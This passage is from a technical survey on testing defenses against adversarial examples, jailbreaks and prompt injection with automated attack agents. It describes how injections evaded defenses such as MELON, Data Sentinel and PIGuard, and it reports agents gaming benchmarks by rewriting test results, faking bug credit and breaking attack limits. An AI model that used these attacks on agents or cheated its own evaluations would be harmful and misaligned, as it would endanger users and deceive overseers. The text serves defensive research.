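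Evaluations of language models can also fail by counting successes that aren't real. *JailMeter* (2026) attributes unreliable success rates to inconsistent criteria and to irrelevant material in the replies. Its judge extracts the evidence from a reply, then counts a success only if that evidence matches the harmful intent and completely answers the original question. On the project's own set of human-labeled replies, the judge was 97.27% accurate and had an F1 score of 93.88%. F1 combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that the judge finds.

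If F1 refers to successful jailbreaks, these two numbers imply that the judge wrongly flags at most about 3.5% of harmless replies. The rate is about 1.8% if half its errors are false successes and half are missed jailbreaks. Over 50 independent attempts, even a 1.8% rate gives a 59% chance of at least one false success, so people still need to read the reported successes.

Some of the 2019 checks can also detect failed automated attacks. An attacker with more information should do at least as well as one with less, but Ma and colleagues found that AutoDojo did worse against PIGuard when given extra information. The same result on an image classifier would suggest a faulty attack, and here it shows that the search can't be close to the strongest possible attack. Another simple check is to run the same attack on the undefended model and on a defense that others have already broken.

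The binarization test appears to have no established equivalent for language models. A useful one would have to plant a weakness that a good attack can approach gradually. Suppose an evaluator trains a model to comply whenever it sees a secret ten-token phrase, then checks whether the attack finds the phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible phrases, so even an excellent attack would fail unless the loss fell as the attack got closer to the right one.

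### Rules for evaluations run by agents

An agent can also attack the test itself. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, cite an audit in which agents reached exploitation rates of 100% on benchmarks such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Some agents used configuration files to rewrite the test results. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the test environment must be more secure than the target, or breaking the environment becomes the easier way to score.

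For an attack on an image classifier, the agent should submit images, and a separate program should score them on the original defense. Agents often rewrite a defense to make it differentiable, and an attack may exploit a mistake in the rewrite. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent writes a faulty test program, crashes it and gets credit for finding a bug in the target. The scoring program needs its own copies of the model, the clean images and the true labels. If the defense is randomized, the program should run each image several times with new random draws, so that one lucky draw doesn't count as a break.

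The scoring program also has to enforce the perturbation limit, since telling the model to obey it isn't enough. In Claudini, Claude made its suffixes longer than the rules allowed. For images, the program should measure the perturbation in the saved files, because saving pixel values as whole numbers can push it over the limit. A bound of 0.03 allows a change of 7.65 on the 0–255 scale, which can round up to 8.

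Testing on held-out targets is essential when the agent produces an attack algorithm. But GPT-5.5's shortcut in Claudini passed such a test, so the evaluator should also try the algorithm on a different task and have someone read the code.

Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend keeping the answers where the agent can't access them, and monitoring its tools, files and web searches from outside. The evaluator can also hide random strings, called canaries, in places that an honest agent has no reason to read. If a canary appears in the agent's output, the score doesn't count. They also suggest running an agent whose only task is to cheat. If it can't compromise the environment on a budget of, say, $10,000, and honest runs cost less, cheating is less likely to explain the scores.

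These rules make successes trustworthy, but a failed run still needs a control. The evaluator can give the same agent a copy of the defense with a planted weakness, as in the binarization test. The agent must not have access to the planted example or the random seed that generated it, because it could use the seed to recreate the example.

Agents also vary from run to run, so Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend repeating each task and reporting the spread and the worst case as well as the average. For a defense, the worst case is the run with the strongest attack. If an agent breaks a defense in 30% of its runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the weakness, and five independent runs have a 17% chance of all missing it.

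## What automated evaluation costs and who uses it

Repeats and controls multiply the cost of an evaluation, so whether anyone runs them depends partly on the price of a single run. The published prices are low, but they cover different things.

### Published costs

| System | What the figure covers | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | Search for an attack on one image defense | 40 to 1,548 minutes on one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card | Running the finished attack; getting the defense's code to work |
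| AutoAdvExBench agent (early 2025) | Attempt to break one image defense | $0.51 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $3.74 (o1) | GPU time; getting the defense's code to work |
| Claudini, random targets | 100 experiments with five targets each | $5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, roughly 35 GPU hours | The agent's own language-model use; held-out tests |
| Claudini, safeguard model | 100 experiments with one query each | $10^{17}$ FLOPs, roughly 4 GPU minutes | The same |
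| AutoRISE | Two searches, 186 rounds in total | $115.85 and about 15.4 hours | People's time for checking the judges' verdicts |

With the standard settings, the attacks that Yao and colleagues found with A3 ran faster than AutoAttack on 18 of the 24 defenses, by a factor of up to 3.6. But someone who evaluates a defense once also has to run the search. Over all 24 defenses, A3 took about 192 hours to search and 65 hours to attack, which is about 2.4 times as long in total as AutoAttack's 109 hours. A shorter search is often good enough, since halving the search time weakened the attacks by at most 0.4 percentage points.

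Extra computation mattered most for k-Winners-Take-All with 30 seconds per image, which the average does not show. The search took 1,548 minutes and the resulting attack took another 2,280, for a total of about 64 hours, compared with less than three hours for AutoAttack.

For AutoAdvExBench, the price per success is more informative than the price per attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 6 of the 51 research defenses at $0.51 per attempt, or about $4 per defense broken. The reasoning model o1 broke 3 at $3.74 per attempt, or about $64 per defense broken. The agent also needed a machine with a 16 GB GPU for 24 to 56 hours, apparently for all 75 defenses, which would be 19 to 45 minutes per defense.

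*Claudini* sets its budgets in FLOPs, and converting these to hours requires an assumption about speed. Suppose a GPU sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. The random-target search then takes

$$\frac{100 \text{ experiments} \times 5 \text{ targets} \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOPs}}{4 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOPs per second} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds per hour}} \approx 35 \text{ hours}.$$

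At a rental price of $2.50 per hour, that is about $90. The real time could be several times longer because some of the attacks process short inputs in small batches, which uses a GPU inefficiently.

On the safeguard model, testing one finished algorithm takes 120 times as much computation as the whole search. Each development attack was limited to $10^{15}$ FLOPs, so the search's 100 attacks take about four minutes at the same speed, not counting the time to load the model. Testing an algorithm on the 40 held-out queries takes $40 \times 3 \times 10^{17} = 1.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, or about eight hours.

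In AutoRISE, a coding agent rewrites a jailbreak program, and three judge models evaluate every prompt and reply. Gautam and colleagues spent 54% to 72% of their budget on the judges. They describe the system as two orders of magnitude cheaper than methods that train an attacker for hundreds to thousands of GPU hours. At $2.50 per GPU hour, AutoRISE is 100 times cheaper only if that training takes about 4,600 hours. It is about 22 times cheaper than 1,000 hours of training.

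They also report that testing another model costs only $1 to $3, but this is the cost of replaying a finished set of prompts, which is no longer an adaptive attack. Adapting to a new defense requires another search, and their two searches cost $41.07 and $74.78.

### Getting the defense's code to work

The two figures for image defenses exclude the work of getting a working copy of the defense. Carlini and colleagues could get code running for only 46 of the 211 papers they selected, and for some of these they needed help from the original authors.

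If each of the 211 attempts took three hours, the total was 633 hours, or about 14 hours of skilled work for each paper whose code ran. At almost any wage, that work costs far more than the few dollars spent on the agent.

Agents may now be able to do some of this reproduction work, but AutoAdvExBench does not test this because it includes only code that already ran. The closest evidence from 2026 is Jailbreak Foundry, which quickly reproduced jailbreak papers, including some without usable code. This suggests missing code is becoming less of an obstacle, but an old image defense may also need a trained network and a library that no longer installs. Giving current agents the 165 papers that people could not reproduce would test this directly.

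This cost falls mainly on outsiders, because the developers of a new defense already have its code and a trained model. They can run an automated attacker for little more than the prices in the table.

### Defense papers and system cards

Some developers now test their own defenses with automated attacks. Liu and colleagues built CAD, a detector that removes injected sentences from text, and tested it and ten other defenses with AutoDojo, which rewrites prompt injections in response to feedback. The table shows results for four of these defenses and an undefended agent, all using GPT-4o-mini. AgentDyn is related to AgentDojo but harder, with longer and more complex tasks. Clean utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when not under attack.

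| Defense | AgentDojo: fixed attack (ASR, %) | AgentDojo: AutoDojo (ASR, %) | AgentDojo: clean utility (%) | AgentDyn: AutoDojo (ASR, %) | AgentDyn: clean utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 52.5 | 65.8 | 35.1 | 46.7 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 26.7 | 44.5 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| CAD | 0.0 | 8.0 | 57.6 | 8.6 | 36.7 |
| Progent | 7.9 | 7.8 | 62.0 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| DRIFT | 2.5 | 6.1 | 49.1 | 9.9 | 18.3 |

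Under the fixed attack, CAD and PIGuard look equally good and Progent looks clearly worse. Under AutoDojo, PIGuard is much weaker than CAD, and CAD loses its lead over Progent. On AgentDojo, the adaptive test would therefore change which defense a developer chose. CAD's remaining advantage over Progent is that it lets the agent complete many more of AgentDyn's tasks.

CAD's evaluation with AutoDojo is a good example of how a defense paper can use an automated attacker, but it isn't independent adoption, because two of the three people behind CAD also built AutoDojo. The test of Heads of Security with Claudini's loop also involved people who built the attack tool, so these two papers show only that the tools' makers can use them. Wider adoption would mean developers with no connection to a tool choosing to run it on their own defenses.

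AI companies have published results of adaptive attack campaigns too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. The figures come from tests with Shade, an adaptive red-teaming system by the security company Gray Swan. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

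These figures are much more useful than a single rate because they cover several budgets. If every attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and a hundred would succeed over 99% of the time. The measured rate rises more slowly, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The attacker still failed in 37% of cases after a hundred attempts, although Narisetty and colleagues describe the probability of a successful attack as climbing towards certainty.

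### A proposed protocol for out-of-band defenses

Narisetty and colleagues use the term "out-of-band" for system-level defenses, such as Progent and CaMeL, that check an agent's actions from outside the model. They argue that most of the evidence for these defenses still comes from fixed attacks, and propose a protocol with these parts:

- **Targets:** defenses with public code, tested on AgentDojo and a second benchmark called Agent Security Bench.
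- **Attacks:** an attacker who knows the policy and optimizes injections against it, forges the labels that mark where data came from, tricks users into approving harmful actions, and looks for side channels that leak information.
- **Measurements:** attack success, performance on ordinary tasks, how often the system asks the user for approval, and the extra computation the defense needs.

Their first trial covered only a small part of this, testing Progent on a 7-billion-parameter open model with one injection template written by hand. Progent normally lets a language model update its policy during a task, so the template presented the harmful action as a routine step that had already been approved.

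| Environment | No defense (ASR, %) | Progent, standard attack (ASR, %) | Progent, adaptive attack (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, although its designers knew how the defense worked. By the reasoning in the 2019 checklist, this suggests that the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the harmless-sounding wording also made the agent less likely to follow the instruction. Taking the stronger attack in each environment gives a mean of 4.8%, which is a fairer estimate. The workspace result can't be used to judge Progent, because the undefended agent also ignored the injections.

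AutoDojo's results on Progent are better evidence because they come from an automated search with a stronger agent. That search also did no better than the fixed attack. But neither test included an attacker who optimized against a known policy, the main case the protocol was written for. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security tools based on this kind of defense, and they describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

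### Autoresearch as the minimum test

Panfilov and colleagues argue in *Claudini* that every new defense should have to withstand attacks developed by autoresearch. They reason that researchers already agree a defense should be tested against attacks tailored to it, and that an agent can now produce such attacks automatically, because attack success is easy to measure and the agent can keep whatever improves it. The agents in their experiments mostly recombined and tuned published methods, so they consider their results a lower bound on what an attacker could do. They conclude that a defense has no credible claim to robustness if it fails against such agents.

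This is a strong argument for requiring the test, which takes little effort from a defense's developers, but passing it means much less than failing it. Yao and colleagues make the related point about A3 that developers should use certified robustness when an application needs a guarantee, because it proves that no attack within a stated bound can succeed.

The proposal also needs to define the test more exactly. In Claudini's experiments, changing the agent or shrinking its library of attacks increased the final loss more than tenfold. A paper that reports only that its defense survived autoresearch could have used a weak agent with a poor library, so it would also have to name the model, the starting library, the number of rounds and the budget for each attack.

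**Unequal compute.** Well-funded groups can search for longer, so two defenses with the same score may have faced very different attackers. Fixing the budget makes comparisons fairer. Claudini does this with FLOPs, and Ma and colleagues gave every competing attack the same number of runs against the target. But no single unit measures all the resources a search uses. If each of Optuna's trials used all five development targets, tuning 25 methods with Optuna took about 870 GPU hours, 25 times as many as Claude's search, but involved no language model fees.

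A fixed budget can also favor expensive defenses. Progent needed about 15 times as many language-model calls per task in the trial by Narisetty and colleagues, so the same money buys far fewer attack attempts against it. A budget that suits most defenses would have been too small to find the successful attack on k-Winners-Take-All. It is therefore better to report results at several budgets, as in the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers who use AutoAdvExBench to report the resources their attacks needed.

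**Defenses tuned to the standard attacker.** Once everyone uses the same test, developers will learn to pass it, deliberately or not. Yao and colleagues note, for example, that adversarial training with cross-entropy can make a model resist attacks that use that loss but not attacks that use others. Liu and colleagues kept AutoDojo's injections out of CAD's training data, but they compared different shares of paraphrased attacks and plotted the best trade-offs under AutoDojo. A developer who picked a setting from that plot would be tuning the defense to AutoDojo without training on it.

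An attacker that writes new attacks for every defense is harder to overfit to than a fixed list of attacks. Ma and colleagues designed AutoDojo so that users can add newly published attacks, either as starting injections or as short descriptions of a strategy. This helps as long as people run the search. Ma and colleagues also published a library of finished injections, and a developer who tests only against those is using a fixed benchmark. The safest check is a final test with a different kind of attacker that the developers did not use while building the defense.

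Anyone can use a released tool to attack real systems. Panfilov and colleagues argue that their attacks are not much stronger than existing ones, that they require access to the model's weights, and that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them. The need for weights protects only models whose weights are secret. Anyone can download GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which their attacks broke.

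AutoDojo and AutoRISE don't need the weights, so this reply fails completely for them. Ma and colleagues describe a realistic attacker as anyone who can post content an agent might read and pay for access to a leading language model. Two searches cost around $116, which won't stop many attackers either. The case for release then depends on whether defenders use the tools first and can fix what they find. Search code helps defenders test new systems, while a library of finished injections gives attackers something to use immediately, so the case for delaying release is stronger for the library than for the code.

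## Whether automation can replace expert insight

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A year later, Yao and colleagues published A3, which automates part of the design process. Both groups drew on the same thirteen broken defenses, so their dispute is partly about how to interpret those cases.

### What "cannot be automated" means

Tramèr and colleagues based their claim on the variety of attacks they needed. They sorted their methods into six recurring themes, such as attacking the whole defense at once, targeting only its important parts, or switching to an objective easier to optimize. No theme applied to more than seven of the thirteen defenses. Yao and colleagues counted nine objective functions among the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also began each attack with a hypothesis about why that defense seemed to work, then tested and revised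 it.

A stronger optimizer alone often would not have helped, because in many of the original evaluations a higher loss did not reliably mean a better attack.

These cases are good evidence that no fixed attack breaks every defense. They don't support the much stronger claim that no program could pick the right attack for each defense. The thirteen cases are therefore a reason not to rely on AutoAttack, which is a fixed attack, but they don't show how well A3 can do, because it assembles a new attack for every defense.

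Yao and colleagues reply that much of this work is trying out combinations of reusable parts. They don't claim to have automated all of it. They compare A3 to neural architecture search, which rarely produces a completely new kind of network but still finds many of the best networks.

The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how much of the work is search and how much is insight. A well-documented 2024 attack that broke a defense helps distinguish search from insight.

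### A break in detail

The defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, combines three ideas:

- It makes copies of the image at several resolutions and adds random noise to each.
- It attaches a small classifier to several layers inside the network, so that each of these layers gives its own score to every class.
- It combines the scores with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop any single layer from deciding the answer.

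Here is CrossMax on made-up scores from three layers, where an attacker has managed to fool only the third:

| | Cat | Dog | Cat, after subtracting the layer's top score | Dog, after subtracting the layer's top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 |

CrossMax next subtracts the highest value in each class's column. Both are 0 here, so nothing changes. It then takes one of the higher values in each column as that class's final score. The released code uses the third highest, but this example has only three layers, so it uses the second highest. Cat gets 0 and dog gets −2, so the answer is still cat. A plain average of the original scores would have chosen dog, with 4.3 to cat's 3.

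The defense had looked convincing. It kept high robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and its gradients looked meaningful to people. An unbounded attack that started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat" produced cat-like features, which researchers had previously seen in truly robust models.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original evaluation could be trusted. They ran the binarization test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which plants an adversarial example for the attack to find. The original attack passed on only 60% of images. They also plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes. Fixing the random noise made the loss much smoother, as did averaging over many random draws, although some small spikes remained.

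They then built up an attack from PGD. The table shows robust accuracy after each change, on 100 test images from each dataset with a perturbation bound of 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, computed on a copy with an average in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
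| The same, with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with hinge loss, more steps and more random draws | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result per image, including a separate APGD attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Replacing CrossMax was the largest single step on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a copy of the defense that used a plain average instead, its accuracy fell reliably. This could mean either that CrossMax was the source of all the robustness or that it was only masking the gradients. They then tried the images that fooled the copy on the real defense. Many fooled it too, so CrossMax had been masking gradients.

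The answers below address whether a program could have found the same attack. They are judgements based on how each kind of tool works, not results from running the tools.

| Step | Component search (A3) | Learned optimizer | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 PGD steps | Only with a wider parameter range, since A3 stops at 200 | No, it changes the direction of steps and not their number | Yes |
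| Average in place of CrossMax | Probably not | No | Plausibly, if it suspects CrossMax |
| EOT | Yes | Partly, since its memory can average noisy gradients | Yes |
| Hinge loss | Yes | No | Yes |
| More steps and random draws | Not within its usual time limit | No | Yes, if the budget allows |

A3 removes only operations that preserve dimensions, so it couldn't remove CrossMax, which takes one row of scores per layer and returns a single row. It might remove a step inside CrossMax, such as the sorting, but it has no option for substituting an average. That option would be easy to add now, and it would help with the next defense that combines layers in an unusual way.

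In the last step, Zhang and colleagues used up to 400 additional iterations and up to 100 random draws per iteration, which can mean computing 40,000 gradients or more for a single image. A3 normally allows each attack at most a few seconds per image, so it would have discarded this one, much as it passed over the slow but effective attack on k-Winners-Take-All.

An agent could write any of these changes in a few lines. It is harder to recognize that CrossMax needs replacing, because the defense runs without errors and returns gradients that look usable. The Claude agent in AutoAdvExBench got stuck on masked gradients in the few runs that reached this stage. But the reasoning that identified CrossMax as the component to replace can be partly automated. A program could replace each component in turn, attack the modified copy and test the resulting images on the real defense. This would show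 whether a replacement works without requiring a hypothesis about why. A3 chooses its surrogate this way, but tries fewer kinds of replacement.

Zhang and colleagues see little invention in their work. They write that breaking a defense is now mainly a matter of applying known techniques rigorously until one works or none are left. Two groups evaluating the defense separately both attacked a copy without CrossMax, which also suggests that this key step was not especially hard to find. The groups later combined their results in one paper.

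Expert work can also be unreliable. The first version of the evaluation applied the perturbation limit anew at each stage of the attack, so its images had changes ten times larger than allowed. Fort, whose defense was being evaluated, found the bug. In the corrected version, the PGD attack saved its images to disk, and a separate script scored them on the original defense.

### People and programs against twelve defenses

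The most direct comparison of human and automated attackers comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections with four methods:

- **Gradient:** GCG, which they used on only one defense.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model proposes an attack, sees the reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. Training then makes the more successful behavior more likely.
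- **Search:** Gemini-2.5 Pro rewrites earlier injections, and another model scores each result from 1 to 10. The search keeps a varied pool of the best ones and stops after 800 queries.
- **People:** more than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

An attack based on reinforcement learning succeeded against four defenses. RPO adds an optimized safety instruction to the prompt, and the attack succeeded against it 98% of the time, compared with 96% for the GCG attack. It succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model not to produce harmful content, and against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions in data. Data Sentinel, the fourth defense, gives a detector model a secret key to repeat and flags the input if the model fails to repeat it. The attack evaded Data Sentinel every time and made the target model perform the attacker's task with over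 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

The other eight were defenses against prompt injection, tested on AgentDojo with both the search and human attackers. One of them, Meta-SecAlign, is itself a model. A fixed injection had a 5% success rate against it, and the search raised that to 96%. The table covers the other seven, each combined with two ordinary models.

| Defense | What it does | Fixed injection, Gemini-2.5 Pro (ASR, %) | Search, Gemini-2.5 Pro (ASR, %) | Search, GPT-5 Mini (ASR, %) |
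|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time on a harmless request and compares its actions | 0 | 89 | 71 |

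On Gemini-2.5 Pro, successful searches were short, with a median of 14 to 46 queries to the first success, depending on the defense.

People did better still. At least one participant succeeded on every challenge in the competition. Of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, the participants together succeeded on all 29 and the search on 69%.

This comparison favors people, because they got credit for a scenario if any of up to several hundred participants broke it, while the search ran once without restarts. Nasr and colleagues found that the search's results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have broken more scenarios. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

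The comparison also favored the search in one way, because the search received the filters' confidence scores, while participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defense was running. The results show that a large group of motivated people finds attacks that a single automated run misses. They don't show that an individual expert beats the search by much, and the search ran on a model from 2025.

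The experiment with MELON comes closest to automating the expert's diagnosis. MELON first lets the agent carry out the user's request and records its actions. It then replaces the request with an instruction to summarize the data and runs the agent again. If the same actions appear in both runs, they probably came from an injection in the data. With no information about MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent. When Nasr and colleagues gave it the paper and implementation details, it soon started generating injections that instructed the agent to ignore them if its task was to summarize. The injected action then appeared only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

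A language model designed this attack around the weakness of one particular defense, working from a description. In AutoAdvExBench, by contrast, giving agents the paper had not helped, mainly because they were stuck on research code. Writing an injection requires no such code, so the model could apply its understanding of the defense directly.

People still did important parts of the work. Nasr and colleagues chose which attack to use on each defense and wrote a separate scoring function for each defense they attacked with reinforcement learning. For Data Sentinel, the score had to reward both making the target produce the attacker's answer and making the detector repeat its secret key. Choosing such an objective is similar to the step that broke the *Odds are Odd* detector. Nasr and colleagues also checked every success by hand. Against StruQ, the attacker had learned to raise its score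 by repeating a string many times so that the model would echo it, which revealed little about the defense.

### Recombining and inventing

By definition, a search cannot leave its search space, which is one argument against automation. CrossMax is an example of a step outside A3's space. This limit matters less when the space contains a close substitute, as A3's partial rediscovery of three handmade attacks showed. People can also add each new technique to the space once someone has found it.

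The argument is much weaker for a language model that writes code, because its search space contains every attack anyone could program. The model is instead limited by which attacks it is likely to propose before the budget runs out, so it may never propose an unusual one.

So far, automated searches have mostly produced familiar ideas. Claudini's agents mainly recombined and tuned published methods. Nasr and colleagues looked through the strategies their search had tried, including encodings, other languages and fake system messages, and noticed none that was completely new.

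But experts who break defenses mostly recombine known techniques too. Tramèr and colleagues used only known tools on the thirteen defenses they tested, Zhang and colleagues did the same in 2024, and Nasr and colleagues say that existing ideas were enough to break the twelve they studied. Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%. If most published defenses can be broken with known ideas, an agent can be a useful evaluator without inventing new ones.

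This record is biased, because researchers are more likely to publish attacks that worked than attacks that failed. It also covers only the defenses people have built so far. BPDA was new in 2018, when Athalye and colleagues needed it to break defenses that existing attacks could not. A defense based on a new principle could again require a new technique, and there is little evidence about how agents would do against such a defense.

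The way researchers set up their agents may also hold back new ideas. In *Claudini*, an agent can test an idea only by running a complete attack, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that this is one reason new ideas were rare. Zhang and colleagues learned a lot from small experiments, such as plotting the loss or switching off the noise, which never produced an attack by themselves. An agent judged only on complete attacks has little reason to run such experiments. Giving it tools for them would be an easy way to test whether it can diagnose a failure.

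Agents are also improving quickly, but much of the earlier progress on AutoAdvExBench came from handling research code better, so we can't assume that diagnosis is improving at the same rate.

### When the goal is hard to define

All these attacks need a goal that a program can measure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is much harder with language models than it was with image classifiers. They divide the difficulty into defining the problem, solving it and evaluating the result.

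There is no formal definition of a harmful answer, and no agreed limit on what an attacker may do. An attacker can write any prompt, and in some threat models can even retrain the model. Some attacks succeed technically but are meaningless. For example, a model that repeats harmful text a user has just typed in gives that user nothing new.

Attacks on language models are hard to optimize because researchers usually have to use a stand-in for the real goal, such as the probability that the reply begins with "Sure". A better optimizer may then make that opening more likely without producing more harmful answers. The results are also hard to evaluate. If a defense filters the model's output with a classifier similar to the one that judges the attacks, it blocks nearly everything the judge would count as harmful. The defense then gets an almost perfect score, even if both classifiers miss the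 same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so an attack may stop working because the company patched the model.

An incorrect score is a serious problem for automation, since a search optimizes whatever score it is given and will usually exploit any error in it. An expert who notices the error can change the score, as Nasr and colleagues did.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the argument applies less to prompt injection, where a program can often check whether the agent took the forbidden action. They also state that manual attacks still outperform automated ones. The competition's results support this claim for a large group of people, but only weakly for individuals.

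They discuss the reply that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which are bound to be messier. They accept that attacks on vaguely defined problems can be worth publishing when the potential harm is clear, but for scientific progress they recommend narrow problems with exact definitions, like the limit on pixel changes for images. Such problems also suit automated search, as Claudini's random-token task showed.

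### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack refutes a claim of robustness whether a person or an automated system found it, but a failed attack is harder to interpret. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can never prove that a defense is robust and can only fail to prove that it is broken. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) adds that evaluators can't tell from a low attack success rate why a defense holds.

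How much a failure should change our minds depends on how often the attack breaks defenses that really are weak. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that a defense is robust, and let $s$ be the probability that the attack breaks it if it is not. If the attack never breaks a robust defense, then after a failure

$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{attack failed}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-s)}.$$

Suppose one in ten new defenses is robust, which may be generous given how many have been broken:

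| Share of weak defenses that the attack breaks | Probability of robustness after a failed attack |
|---|---|
| 30% | 14% |
| 70% | 27% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

If an attack breaks 30% of weak defenses, its failure against a defense is almost no evidence that the defense is robust. Even if the attack breaks 90% of weak defenses, a defense that survives it is about as likely to be weak as robust. For a new kind of defense, the share of weak defenses that the attack breaks, $s$, is also unknown, because evaluators can only measure it on defenses that someone has already broken.

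When the search partly fails, its results can be misleading. Against GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded 75% of the time without a defense and 47% with Spotlighting, which suggests that Spotlighting helps. In the competition, participants attacked the same model on one scenario, at two reasoning settings. With Spotlighting, 0.4% and 0.9% of their submissions succeeded, compared with 0.5% and 0.2% without it. These rates are too low and too dependent on who took part for a precise comparison, but they show no sign that Spotlighting protects the model.

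The formula applies equally to human experts, whose failure to break a defense doesn't prove it is robust either. An expert can also record which explanations they considered and ruled out, so that others can judge how thorough the attempt was. An agent could keep such a record too.

Some defenses protect the agent by design, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on failed attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted data. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection can't change an existing plan, so the attack would have been certain to fail. But this protection covers only tasks that the agent can plan in advance.
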